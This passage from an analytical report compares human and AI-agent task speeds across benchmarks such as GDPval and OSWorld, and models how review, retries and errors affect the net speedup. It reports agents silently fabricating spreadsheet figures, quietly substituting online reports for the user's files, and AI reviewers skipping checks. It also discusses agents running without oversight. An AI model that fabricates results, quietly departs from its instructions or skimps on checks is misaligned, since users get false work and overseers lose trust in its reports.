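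An agent can also shorten tool time by making calls in parallel. If it needs to read three files, it can request them together, and the three calls take only as long as the slowest one. According to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Claude Fable 5 made an average of 10.4 parallel tool calls per run on a set of software tasks, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 made none. If the bug-fixing agent made its 60 calls in 20 groups of three and wrote the same number of tokens, its tools would take 100 seconds and its waits 40. The run would take 640 seconds instead of 920, a saving of 30%, which is nearly as much as tripling the output speed would save.

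Some tool time is out of the agent's control. A five-minute test suite takes five minutes whether an agent or a person starts it. The more of a job these steps take up, the closer the raw speed ratio comes to 1, however fast the model writes.

### Waiting for servers and people

Every request to a model begins with a wait for the first token, while the request travels to the server, queues, and goes through the reading stage. Quilici and colleagues give 0.2 to 5 seconds as the usual range for services that run agents, measured at the level that 90% of requests stay under. They combine this wait with output speed in a single figure:

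effective speed = *n* / (*f* + *n*/*s*)

where *f* is now the wait for the first token in seconds. The wait matters a great deal for agents because their responses are short. Take a response of 413 tokens and a first-token wait of two seconds. A model that writes 60 tokens per second has an effective speed of 46, but one that writes 1,000 has an effective speed of only 171.

OpenAI ran into this problem when it prepared its fast coding model. Each turn of its coding agent, Codex, was a separate request, and the servers processed the whole conversation again every time. The model's slow writing hid this overhead at 65 tokens per second, but users would have noticed it at 1,000 tokens per second. Yu and Nathan describe how OpenAI first cut the wait for the first token by close to 45%, then kept one connection open for the whole run so that its servers had to process only what was new. Together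 the changes made agent runs up to 40% faster. The gain depends on the number of turns. InfoQ reports that Cline, which makes a coding agent, tested the open connection and found that simple tasks ran about 15% faster and complex ones with many tool calls about 39% faster.

Some requests fail and the agent has to send them again. In Artificial Analysis' tests of Anthropic's newest models, the failure rate ranged from zero to 4.4%, depending on the model and the effort setting. At a rate of 3%, an agent making 60 requests would repeat about two of them.

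People can cause much longer waits than servers. In records of agents in everyday use, Chang and colleagues found that sessions often sat idle for minutes or hours between steps. If the bug-fixing agent asks for permission once and its owner takes ten minutes to reply, the run takes 25 minutes instead of 15. Tripling the output speed would then save 22% of the time instead of 36%. Whether to count the ten minutes depends on the purpose of the measurement, as it does with a programmer's wait for a colleague.

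### Making a timing repeatable

The variation that keeps METR from publishing exact agent times appears even with one model at one setting. With GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, Artificial Analysis measured 54 tokens per second and later 45. A changed definition may explain part of the difference, because Artificial Analysis now includes the wait for the first token in its time per task and previously did not. But measurements under the new definition also differ. One gave 45 tokens per second and 19.2 minutes per task, and another gave 37 tokens per second and 23.3 minutes. The model wrote about 52,000 tokens per task in both cases, so the extra four minutes came from slower service, not more work by the model.

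Load on the server is one possible cause. Yuan and colleagues tested its effect by raising the number of agents that shared one server. Each request's speed fell from 30 tokens per second with 15 agents to 10 with 25, because the agents' caches no longer fitted in the chips' memory and the server had to keep recomputing them. Customers of a commercial service usually cannot see how busy it is, so they can only record the time of day of each run and repeat the run at other hours.

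Speed changes caused by the agent software can also be mistaken for effects of the model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model completed web-browsing tasks 1.9 times faster than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had updated the Codex software at the same time, so the 1.9 figure combines the effects of the new model and the new software.

For others to repeat a timing, its report needs to give at least the following:

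- the model's exact version, its effort setting, and any limit on tokens or turns
- the provider and the tier of service, including any fast mode
- the date and time of each run, and how many agents shared the server if that is known
- the agent software and its version, and whether it made tool calls in parallel
- the computer and network on which the tools ran, and any outside services they used
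- which waits the total includes, above all waits for people

It should also give the times when each request started, when its first and last tokens arrived, and when each tool started and stopped. With these, a reader can fill in every term of the formula and work out how long the same run would have taken with a faster model or slower tools. A single run is not enough, because an agent may take different steps each time. Chang and colleagues found that even within one run of a coding agent, some model calls took up to 30 times as long as others.

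## Timed comparisons on the same tasks

Researchers who timed people and agents on the same tasks found raw speed ratios (the person's time divided by the agent's) from about 0.02, where the agent took 50 times as long, to 90 or more. The low ratios come mostly from agents clicking through software designed for people, and the high ones from agents writing whole documents and programs.

### Freelancers and agents on 16 jobs

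Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 freelancers and four agents doing 16 office jobs, such as checking attendance data and designing a company's landing page. For each job, they used Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, to hire three people who already worked in the relevant field. The freelancers could use any software, and they used AI tools in about a quarter of their recordings. A program logged every mouse and keyboard action. The agents were two commercial products, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

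On tasks that both agents and people completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, a raw speed ratio of 1/(1 − 0.883), or about 8.5. The abstract describes this as "88.3% faster", which taken literally would be a ratio of less than two. The introduction gives a range of 88.3–96.6% faster, but the upper figure seems to be the reduction in actions. Reading it as a reduction in time would give a ratio of 29.

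Wang and colleagues left out the jobs that either side failed, because an agent that gives up after two minutes looks very fast. This made little difference to the result, as the saving over all jobs was 88.6%. But it also selected jobs that suit agents. The agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the freelancers', and they did worst at steps that are hard to do by writing a program, such as reading the numbers off a scanned bill. The figure of 8.5 applies only to work these agents could already do, and doesn't measure how long they would have needed to do the rest properly.

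Some of the failures looked like finished work. One agent could not read a set of bills, so it made up plausible amounts and delivered them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading the company reports the user had supplied and searched online for reports instead. If nobody checked the results, a timed comparison would count both as quick completions.

The freelancers also went further beyond the instructions than the agents did. Two thirds of the freelancers who made a landing page designed it for phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent designed for laptops only. Some of the freelancers' extra time therefore went into making a better product, which a checklist of the stated requirements would not show.

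The 8.5-fold difference is consistent with METR's statement that agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. On the jobs both sides completed, Wang and colleagues counted one agent action for every 28 human actions. This ratio depends on the counting rule, because typing a phrase counts as one action for a person and writing an entire file counts as one for an agent. Merging consecutive keystrokes and scrolls reduced the average human recording from 5,831 actions to 981. METR adds that many agents write code much faster than programmers do.

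### GDPval and "100 times faster"

The best-known large speed ratio comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of professional tasks that OpenAI built to compare its models with experts. Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, turned their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the speed comparison uses 220 of them, five from each occupation. Other experts in the same occupation compared the model's product with the human one without being told which was which.

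The experts reported how long each task takes in real life, but nobody timed them. Several reviewers from the same occupation checked the reports and corrected errors. The average was 404 minutes, or a little under seven hours. OpenAI sent each task to each model three times and averaged the response times. The table shows the resulting ratios and the minutes per task they imply.

| Model | Raw speed ratio | Minutes per task | How often graders preferred the model's work |
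|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 327 | 1.2 | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 186 | 2.2 | 29.1% |
| o3 | 161 | 2.5 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | 90 | 4.5 | 39.0% |

People often quote this result as "100 times faster", rounding up from 90 for GPT-5. The 90 is also imprecise. Elsewhere in the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues list a mean human time of 9.49 hours and a median of five hours for the same 220 tasks, which would give ratios of 127 and 67 with GPT-5's time of 4.5 minutes.

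A bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't account for quality. GPT-4o has by far the highest ratio but the worst work, which graders preferred to the expert's only one time in eight. By the paper's calculation, GPT-5's speed advantage falls below 1.5 times when an expert has to review its work and redo whatever isn't good enough.

The experts' 404 minutes may also include work that the models never had to do. The models received a complete written request, whereas professionals often have to find out what a client wants and where the data are, and the experts may have counted that time in their reported hours. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out some of this information, such as where to find particular data, the quality of GPT-5's work fell.

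The same problem is worse in a newer study of current models. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, eight building-engineering projects that engineers had already completed. The agents averaged nine minutes per run and scored 78 out of 100. The engineers scored 84 and reported spending between eight and 160 hours. Dividing those times by nine minutes gives ratios from about 50 to more than 1,000.

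The nine minutes don't include the time spent carefully preparing the task. When the agents worked from the engineers' original requests, they succeeded 5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues then had a language model question each engineer about anything vague or missing and write a fuller request, and the success rate rose to 76%. An employer would have to count the time the engineer spent answering those questions, which could easily exceed nine minutes.

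### Operating a computer by screen and mouse

In 2025, agents that worked from screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard were far slower than people. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two leading open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 everyday tasks in desktop software. An agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs in a document, which the researchers estimated would take a person with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds. Agent S2 took more than 40 minutes to create a user account with access to a single folder, and GTA1 took almost twice as long.

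Calls to language models took up nearly all of this time. After each click, the agent took a new screenshot, sent it to a model with the history of the task, waited for a plan, and then made further calls to choose or check the action. The calls got slower as the history grew. Mistakes added more time. When GTA1 was told to make Bing the default search engine, it spent 72 of its 100 steps in loops because the small model that located things on the screen repeatedly gave the wrong location. One loop lasted 27 minutes.

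Abhyankar and colleagues did not time people on these tasks. Their human reference is a list of the fewest steps each task needs, which two graduate students worked out by hand. The paper's headline result is that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. This range comes from dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by efficiency scores of 15.6% and 9.6%. Steps spent on failed tasks also lower those scores, so the result is neither a plain count of extra steps nor a ratio of times.

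The tasks came from an earlier benchmark, *OSWorld* (2024), which did time people. Computer-science students with basic computer skills did all 369 tasks, having never seen the tasks or the software before. Their median time was 112 seconds per task, and they got 72% right.

The best current agents are slightly faster than that. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 combinations of model and settings on 50 tasks chosen to represent OSWorld. Timing runs from when the agent receives the instruction until it finishes or reaches a limit, so it excludes preparing the computer and scoring the result. GPT-6 Astra at low effort averaged 89.5 seconds over five repeats and scored 91%, making it about 1.25 times as fast as the students, who took 112 seconds.

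Most agents are still slower than the students. Only eight of the 56 combinations had an average time below the students' median, and two of those eight scored lower than the students. Kimi K3, an open model, almost matched Astra's score at its highest effort setting but took more than seven minutes per task. The slowest combination took over 12 minutes.

The 1.25 ratio compares an average for agents with a median for people, on slightly different sets of tasks. Some tasks took the students 15 minutes or more, so their average was probably well above 112 seconds, and the true ratio is probably higher. But people who knew the software would have been much faster than the students. In *OSExpert* (2026), experts finished tasks in professional software in 11 to 48 seconds on average, depending on the type of task, and agents took about five to 50 times as long. At least one of those agents, OpenAI's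 Computer-Use-Preview, was a 2025 model that completed almost none of the tasks.

Agents were also slower than people on two other benchmarks from 2026. *ClawBench* (2026) covers 153 everyday online tasks, which took people a median of 266 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 593 seconds and Qwen 3.5 took 621. Sonnet's successful runs took longer than its failures, at 698 seconds against 540, so counting only successes would lower the ratio of human time to Sonnet's time from 0.45 to 0.38. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents on individual parts of an interface. The fastest agent took 3.7 times as long as a person, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long. The slowest needed about 72 seconds for each success, which implies that a person needed about three. These agents ran on models older or smaller than GPT-6 Astra.

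Astra gains much of its speed by sending several actions in one response. On the OSWorld tasks it made about 19 actions in six batches. In one batch it might click on a field, type into it and press Enter without checking the screen in between. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited it to one action per response and used a higher effort setting, its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview was faster when it reasoned more, taking 268 seconds at medium effort and 492 at low, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that did not work. Astra became slower when the researchers removed the two-second wait that the usual test software leaves between each action and the next screenshot. Without that wait, Astra sometimes received a screenshot taken before a window had opened and had to ask for another, and its average time rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds.

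Agents have a larger advantage on longer screen work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Aggarwal and colleagues ran 52 of these tasks, and Astra at high effort averaged 15 minutes, about a sixth of the human time. It scored 75%, but that score includes partial credit, so its runs often ended with the task unfinished. Run times can therefore be misleading. GLM-5V Turbo stopped after 33 minutes on average, about a third of the human time, but scored 1.5%.

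### Contests on one clock

Most contests can't be used to calculate speed ratios because their results show only what each side had achieved by the deadline. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but a system that solved its problems in ten minutes would have earned the same medal as one that needed the whole session.

In computer security, *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared agents and people at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form alone. The comparison used two puzzles modelled on capture-the-flag contests, where the aim is to break into a program and retrieve a hidden file. The human results came from an earlier study with 48 participants. Doria and colleagues gave nine models the same puzzles and analysis software, and let each model try each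 puzzle five times. They used a language model to grade the written reports on seven points of understanding.

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 came within one point of the strongest human analysts on both puzzles. Doria and colleagues also write that agents have an "enormous advantage of speed". The researchers ranked the analysts by points of understanding scored per unit of time, so the human standard was demanding for both understanding and speed.

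The human analysts kept returning to parts of the program they had already looked at, while the strong agents fetched large amounts of code from all over it and rarely looked at anything twice. The agents' approach works only if the program fits into what a model can read at once. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs and found that 1.9% to 39.1% of them, depending on the type, were too big even for a model that can read a million tokens. The two puzzles were small, so the agents may do worse on large programs.

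*Realtime-Bench* (2026) tests people and agents in situations that keep changing while they think. In games, people succeeded 72% of the time and the best agent 32%. People acted every 0.87 seconds in the games, and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and people 7%. People may have done worse there because they needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules, while agents could take in detailed instructions quickly. These success rates don't give a speed ratio, but they bear more directly on who can respond in time than most of the ratios do, because a correct action that came too late counted as a failure.

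### Why the results differ so much

A raw speed ratio is the product of two simpler ratios:

raw speed ratio = (human actions / agent actions) × (human time per action / agent time per action)

Agents take longer per action than people. In the games of *Realtime-Bench*, they took 3 to 13 times as long. The fastest agent in *ComponentBench* used a method that typically needed about as many steps as a person, but it took 3.7 times as long. Wang and colleagues' agents took 1/28 as many actions as people and 1/8.5 of the time, so each action took about 3.3 times as long. These studies count actions differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

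The first factor varies enormously. When an agent has to replace each human click with a click of its own, the first factor is about 1 and the agent is slower than the person. When it can write a program that does the work of 28 human actions, it is 8.5 times as fast as the person, even though each of its actions is slow. Wang and colleagues found that their agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including design work that people did by eye. The same effect appears within a single model. Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra clean up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet five times. Once it filled the whole column with one formula and finished in 40 seconds. Another time it entered formulas for successive rows separately and took 97 seconds.

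Task length matters for a similar reason. The table lists the studies that give a human time, from shortest task to longest.

| Study | Human time per task | Raw speed ratio | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ComponentBench* | about 3 seconds | 0.05–0.27 | GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 mini |
| *OSExpert* | 11–48 seconds | 0.02–0.2 | several, including one from early 2025 |
| *OSWorld*, agents timed by Aggarwal and colleagues | 112 seconds | 1.25 | GPT-6 Astra |
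| *ClawBench* | 266 seconds | 0.43–0.45 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 |
| *OSWorld 2.0*, agents timed by Aggarwal and colleagues | 1.6 hours | 6 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 6.7 hours | 90 | GPT-5 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 8–160 hours | 50–1,000 | Claude 5.5 and GPT-5.6 families |

The ratio tends to rise with the length of the task, except for the OSWorld result, which comes from a much newer model than the results beside it. An agent needs several seconds for even the simplest response, so it cannot beat a person at a three-second task. A seven-hour job involves a lot of reading and drafting, which a model can do in bulk.

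But the last two rows also differ from the others in how human time was measured and which agent products were counted. Workers reported the human times for these tasks, while most of the times for shorter tasks come from timing people. Exaggeration alone is unlikely to explain the gap in ratios, since the GDPval ratio would still be 45 if the experts had reported twice their true hours. Both studies also count every product the agents delivered, whatever its quality. All the ratios above 10 come from comparisons with both features. Among comparisons that timed both people and agents and counted only successes, the highest ratio is Wang and colleagues' 8.5.

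Wang and colleagues, Patwardhan and colleagues, and Abhyankar and colleagues all used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results predate current models. Newer models are clearly faster on screen tasks, but they may be slower on written work because better models often reason for longer. In the GDPval table, the ratio falls from 327 to 90 as the quality of the work rises.

The effort setting now affects speed more than the choice of model did then. If GPT-6 Astra took as long on GDPval tasks as it did in Artificial Analysis's tests, its raw speed ratio would be 130 at low effort and 21 at maximum effort.

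## Counting failures, retries and checking

GPT-5 finished the GDPval tasks 90 times faster than the experts, but an expert who checked its work and redid any unacceptable results would have finished only 1.1 to 1.4 times faster than one working alone. The difference depends on four quantities: the time *H* a person needs for the task, the time *M* an agent takes per attempt, the time *R* a person takes to check one attempt, and the probability *w* that an attempt is acceptable.

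Suppose the agent gets one try. A person checks the result and, if it isn't acceptable, does the whole task by hand. The attempt and the check always cost *M* + *R*, and with probability 1 − *w* the person spends *H* as well:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

The person could instead send the agent back until it delivers something acceptable. There is always a first attempt, a second with probability 1 − *w*, a third with probability (1 − *w*)², and so on. If every attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before, these terms add up to 1/*w* attempts on average:

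expected time = (*M* + *R*)/*w*

Dividing *H* by either result gives a net speed ratio. For GPT-5, Patwardhan and colleagues set *H* to 404 minutes, the average time experts reported, and *M* to 4.5 minutes. They set *R* to 109 minutes, the average time a grader took to assess a task on first seeing it, as recorded by software, and *w* to 0.39, the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work to the expert's. One try, followed by a redo if it fails, takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, a ratio of 1.12. Retrying until the work is acceptable takes 113.5/0.39 = 291 minutes, a ratio of 1.39.

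| Model | *w* | Raw speed ratio | One try, then redo | Retry until accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o has the highest raw speed ratio but slows the expert down. An expert who kept retrying GPT-4o until its output was acceptable would take more than twice as long as one who never used it.

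Either way of working saves time only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, the time one checked attempt takes divided by the time the task takes by hand. For GPT-5 that threshold is 28%. The same threshold applies to a second attempt after a first one fails, as long as the chance of success hasn't changed.

GPT-5's own speed has little effect on the retry ratio. Instant answers would have raised the ratio from 1.39 to 1.45, while halving the time experts needed to review the model's work would have raised it to 2.7.

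### What counts as a check, and as a failure

An ordinary review may take less than the graders' 109 minutes. They were new to the task and had to compare at least two products, while a manager who had assigned the work would already know what to look for. If a review took 30 minutes, the ratios would be 1.4 for one try and 4.6 for retrying.

The comparison also leaves out review of the expert's work, though Patwardhan and colleagues note that such reviews are common. If a supervisor also spent 109 minutes reviewing the expert's work, and always approved it, the ratios would rise to 1.20 and 1.76. A professional who sends work back normally explains what was wrong, so later attempts should be better and quicker to review than the first.

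Task length has the opposite effect. GDPval's win rates were highest for tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so the model failed more often on tasks that take longer to redo. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average task time therefore underestimates the time spent redoing failed tasks. If half the tasks take 120 minutes and the model wins 50% of them, while the other half take 688 minutes and it wins 28%, the averages are still 404 minutes and 39%. But redoing failed tasks then adds an average of 278 minutes per task instead of 246, and the one-try ratio falls from 1.12 to 1.03.

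The definition of *w* probably makes a bigger difference than any of these. Under it, an attempt fails unless a grader thought it better than an experienced professional's work, a higher standard than most employers set. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate GPT-5's losing entries, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of the comparisons, this implies that at most about 18% of its products were unfit for use. With *w* at 0.82, the ratios would be about 2.2 for one try and 2.9 for retrying.

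A flawed draft may also need only a small repair. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats the repair time as unknown, anywhere from zero to a full redo, and the GDPval figures then give a speedup between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper end is *H*/(*M* + *R*) = 404/113.5, the speedup if no draft needed redoing. Even a perfect model could not exceed it while people spent 109 minutes reviewing each product. Going much faster would require reviewing more quickly or reviewing less.

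### Time saved and errors passed on

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo, an independent researcher, argues that many studies of AI at work count the time saved but not the time spent dealing with mistakes. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once. This saved him 44 seconds, but one morning he spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

In Lijo's main example, two analysts use the same AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Timing alone makes the second analyst look far more productive, even though someone else will have to deal with the two wrong figures, which may take that person much longer than the 28 minutes the analyst saved.

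Lijo therefore wants studies to report two numbers, the time saved and the increase in the share of finished work that contains an error. Dividing the minutes saved per task by that increase gives the break-even time for dealing with an error. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with later.

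This calculation can change the conclusion about whether a tool is worth using. Lijo applies it to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got it right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes, or 30%, but their error rate was 24.5 percentage points higher. The break-even time is 11.5/0.245, or about 47 minutes, so the AI was worth using only if a client could discover and undo a wrong recommendation in less than 47 minutes.

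How carefully people check also depends on how good they think the AI is, so *R* isn't constant. In Lijo's mathematical model, a worker looks for an error until further looking would take more time than it is likely to save. If an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with when missed, the worker should check for about 18 minutes when 30% of drafts contain an error and about six minutes when 3% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished work still contains an error. In the model, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is so reliable that the worker should stop checking.

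People may trust an AI too much and check its work too little. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs about company results and could look up the true figures one line at a time. A planted wrong figure appeared in 30% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the correct error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the times stated in the instructions, the reviewers saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. This was a small experiment with one model following explicit time estimates, so it is weak evidence of how people behave, but agents now commonly check other agents' work.

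### When nobody checks

With no human review, *R* drops out of the formula and the expected time is *M*/*w*. For GPT-5 on GDPval, that is 4.5/0.39 = 11.5 minutes, or about 35 times faster than the expert. This assumes that the agent can tell instantly whether an attempt is good enough, and tries again if it isn't.

The unreviewed case matters because concern about AI outpacing its overseers is largely about agents that act without waiting for approval. Someone using an agent to attack computer systems has no reason to have an expert spend 109 minutes reviewing each attempt. A company that considers review too slow has no reason to do so either, and the difference between 1.39 and 35 gives companies a strong incentive to skip it. Using the low figure to reassure people about unsupervised agents would be a mistake, since most of the time it includes is human review.

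Whether 35 is realistic depends on the task. An agent trying to break into a computer finds out at once whether it got in, and an agent writing a formal proof can run a program that checks every step. Judging a marketing plan is much harder. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to grade GDPval work, and it agreed with human graders 66% of the time. The human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so it isn't always clear what a correct verdict would be.

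An agent that checks its work poorly will look faster than one that checks it well. The table assumes that checking takes no time and that the agent accepts all good work and a given share of the work that isn't good enough.

| Share of inadequate attempts the agent accepts | Minutes per delivered product | Apparent speed ratio | Share of delivered products that are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
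| 0% | 11.5 | 35 | 0% |
| 20% | 8.8 | 46 | 24% |
| 50% | 6.5 | 62 | 44% |
| 100% | 4.5 | 90 | 61% |

The last row is GPT-5's raw ratio. Whoever uses the product bears the consequences of the errors, as would have happened when the agent in Wang and colleagues' study made up the amounts on bills it couldn't read.

Lijo's break-even cost also applies here. Sending out GPT-5's first attempt unread saves about 400 minutes per task. If 18% of those products are unfit for use, and the expert's never are, this saves time overall as long as an unfit product takes less than about 37 hours on average to put right. That limit is generous for a slide deck, but about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or nearly one product in 55, were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. Patwardhan and colleagues say that their time and cost figures don't cover such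 mistakes.

Errors also spread when later work builds on earlier work. In October 2026 OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company revised 14 manuscripts the next day and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Readers found these problems quickly because the results were public. An agent that builds on its own unchecked work could get much further before anyone notices an error.

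### When the same tasks keep failing

The retry formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. This is wrong for software tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, where METR found that the model always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed third, so it can't raise the success rate much above two thirds.

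If an agent's success rate averages 50% across a mix of very easy and very hard tasks, a single attempt succeeds half the time, just as it would if every task had a 50% chance, but retries help much less.

| Attempts allowed | Success if attempts are independent | Success with METR's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% |

A failed first attempt is evidence that the agent can't do the task. In this example, the agent can't do two thirds of the tasks that fail once, and a second attempt has only a one in six chance of success. Suppose a person needs 120 minutes for the task, and an attempt with its check takes 30. An attempt is then worth making only if its chance of success is at least 25%, which is well below the chance for the first attempt but above the chance for the second. Handing the task to a person after one failure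 takes 90 minutes on average, and allowing a second attempt first takes 95. If attempts were independent, allowing the second would reduce the average to 75 minutes.

The one-try figure of 1.12 for GDPval is safer than the retry figure of 1.39 because the one-try formula doesn't depend on whether failures repeat. The retry formula gives an infinite expected time if even one task in a thousand is beyond the agent, because it puts no limit on retries. In practice, anyone using agents needs to set one.

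"Always failed" is also a little too strong. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all six runs more than half the time. An operator who ran the same task a hundred times would almost certainly get at least one success. That matters for mathematics, software attacks and other work where a program can identify a successful result, but it doesn't help someone who has to review every attempt by hand.

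Changing something between attempts helps more than repeating the same attempt. A person can explain the mistake, supply a missing file, or give the task to a different model. These changes can make an impossible task possible, but they often require a person to work out what went wrong, and that time belongs in *R*.

### The half-life model

In a 2025 essay, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, measured in the time a person would take. Its chance of getting through the whole task then halves with each additional half-life, as with a radioactive atom:

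*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the half-life, which is the same as the 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task, 25% on a two-hour task and about 6% on a four-hour task. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate.

Ord found that the model fitted the results of METR's original study well. He took this as a sign that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task, but he left open whether the model would hold for other kinds of work. The model also implies that horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. METR does find very similar trends at 50% and 80%, but this is weak evidence for the model, because METR's curve implies the same thing if its slope stays fixed.

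If the model is right, checking early saves a lot of work. On a task four half-lives long, an agent that works to the end before anyone checks will succeed one time in 16, so it needs 16 full-length attempts on average. If a test after each quarter of the task can catch any mistake, each quarter needs two attempts on average, and the total work is twice that of a single run.

Later evidence mostly counts against the simple model. If the hazard were constant, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, which for GPT-5 would be 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. GPT-5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard would predict from its performance on long ones.

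METR's three-way split is even harder to reconcile with the model. If only task length mattered, GPT-5 would have had between a 40% and a 63% chance of success on every task between 90 minutes and three hours long. The chance of six successes in a row on a given task would have been under 7%, and the chance of six failures under 5%. Each happened on about a third of the tasks. Tasks that take people the same time can evidently differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

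This variety could explain the other mismatch too. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but the hazard is high for some tasks and low for others. An agent would fail some short tasks because it does that kind of task badly, and would still succeed at some very long ones. A curve drawn through all the tasks would start to fall earlier than Ord's and then flatten out. So Ord may be right about how an agent fails within a single task, even though one half-life can't describe a collection of tasks.

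The choice of curve makes the most difference at high success rates, which matter to anyone planning to leave an agent unsupervised. The table is for a model with a 27-hour horizon, the longest that Kinniment and colleagues report for a public model. The last column assumes that METR's curve still has its 2025 slope.

| Success rate | Longest task, half-life model | Longest task, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
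| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Both entries in the last row are extrapolations, and either could be far off.

### Success rates on real work

A value of *w* from a benchmark may be much too high for ordinary work. METR calls its clearly specified, automatically scored tasks "cleaner" than most paid work. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

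In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), a futurist and science-fiction writer, tries to quantify the gap by comparing models' horizons, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, on benchmarks and inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, whose benchmark horizon Naam puts at 26.7 hours, the ratios are 133 and 177, which imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

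Naam estimated the benchmark horizons in this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than using METR's measurements. His 26.7 hours looks too long for an 80% horizon, because Kinniment and colleagues' 27 hours, measured more than two months later, is a 50% horizon. If 80% horizons are still about five times shorter than 50% horizons, the best public model has an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours. That is 27 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 36 times his figure for Google, so his lower pair of ratios is roughly right and his higher pair is several times too large.

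OpenAI published its figures in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

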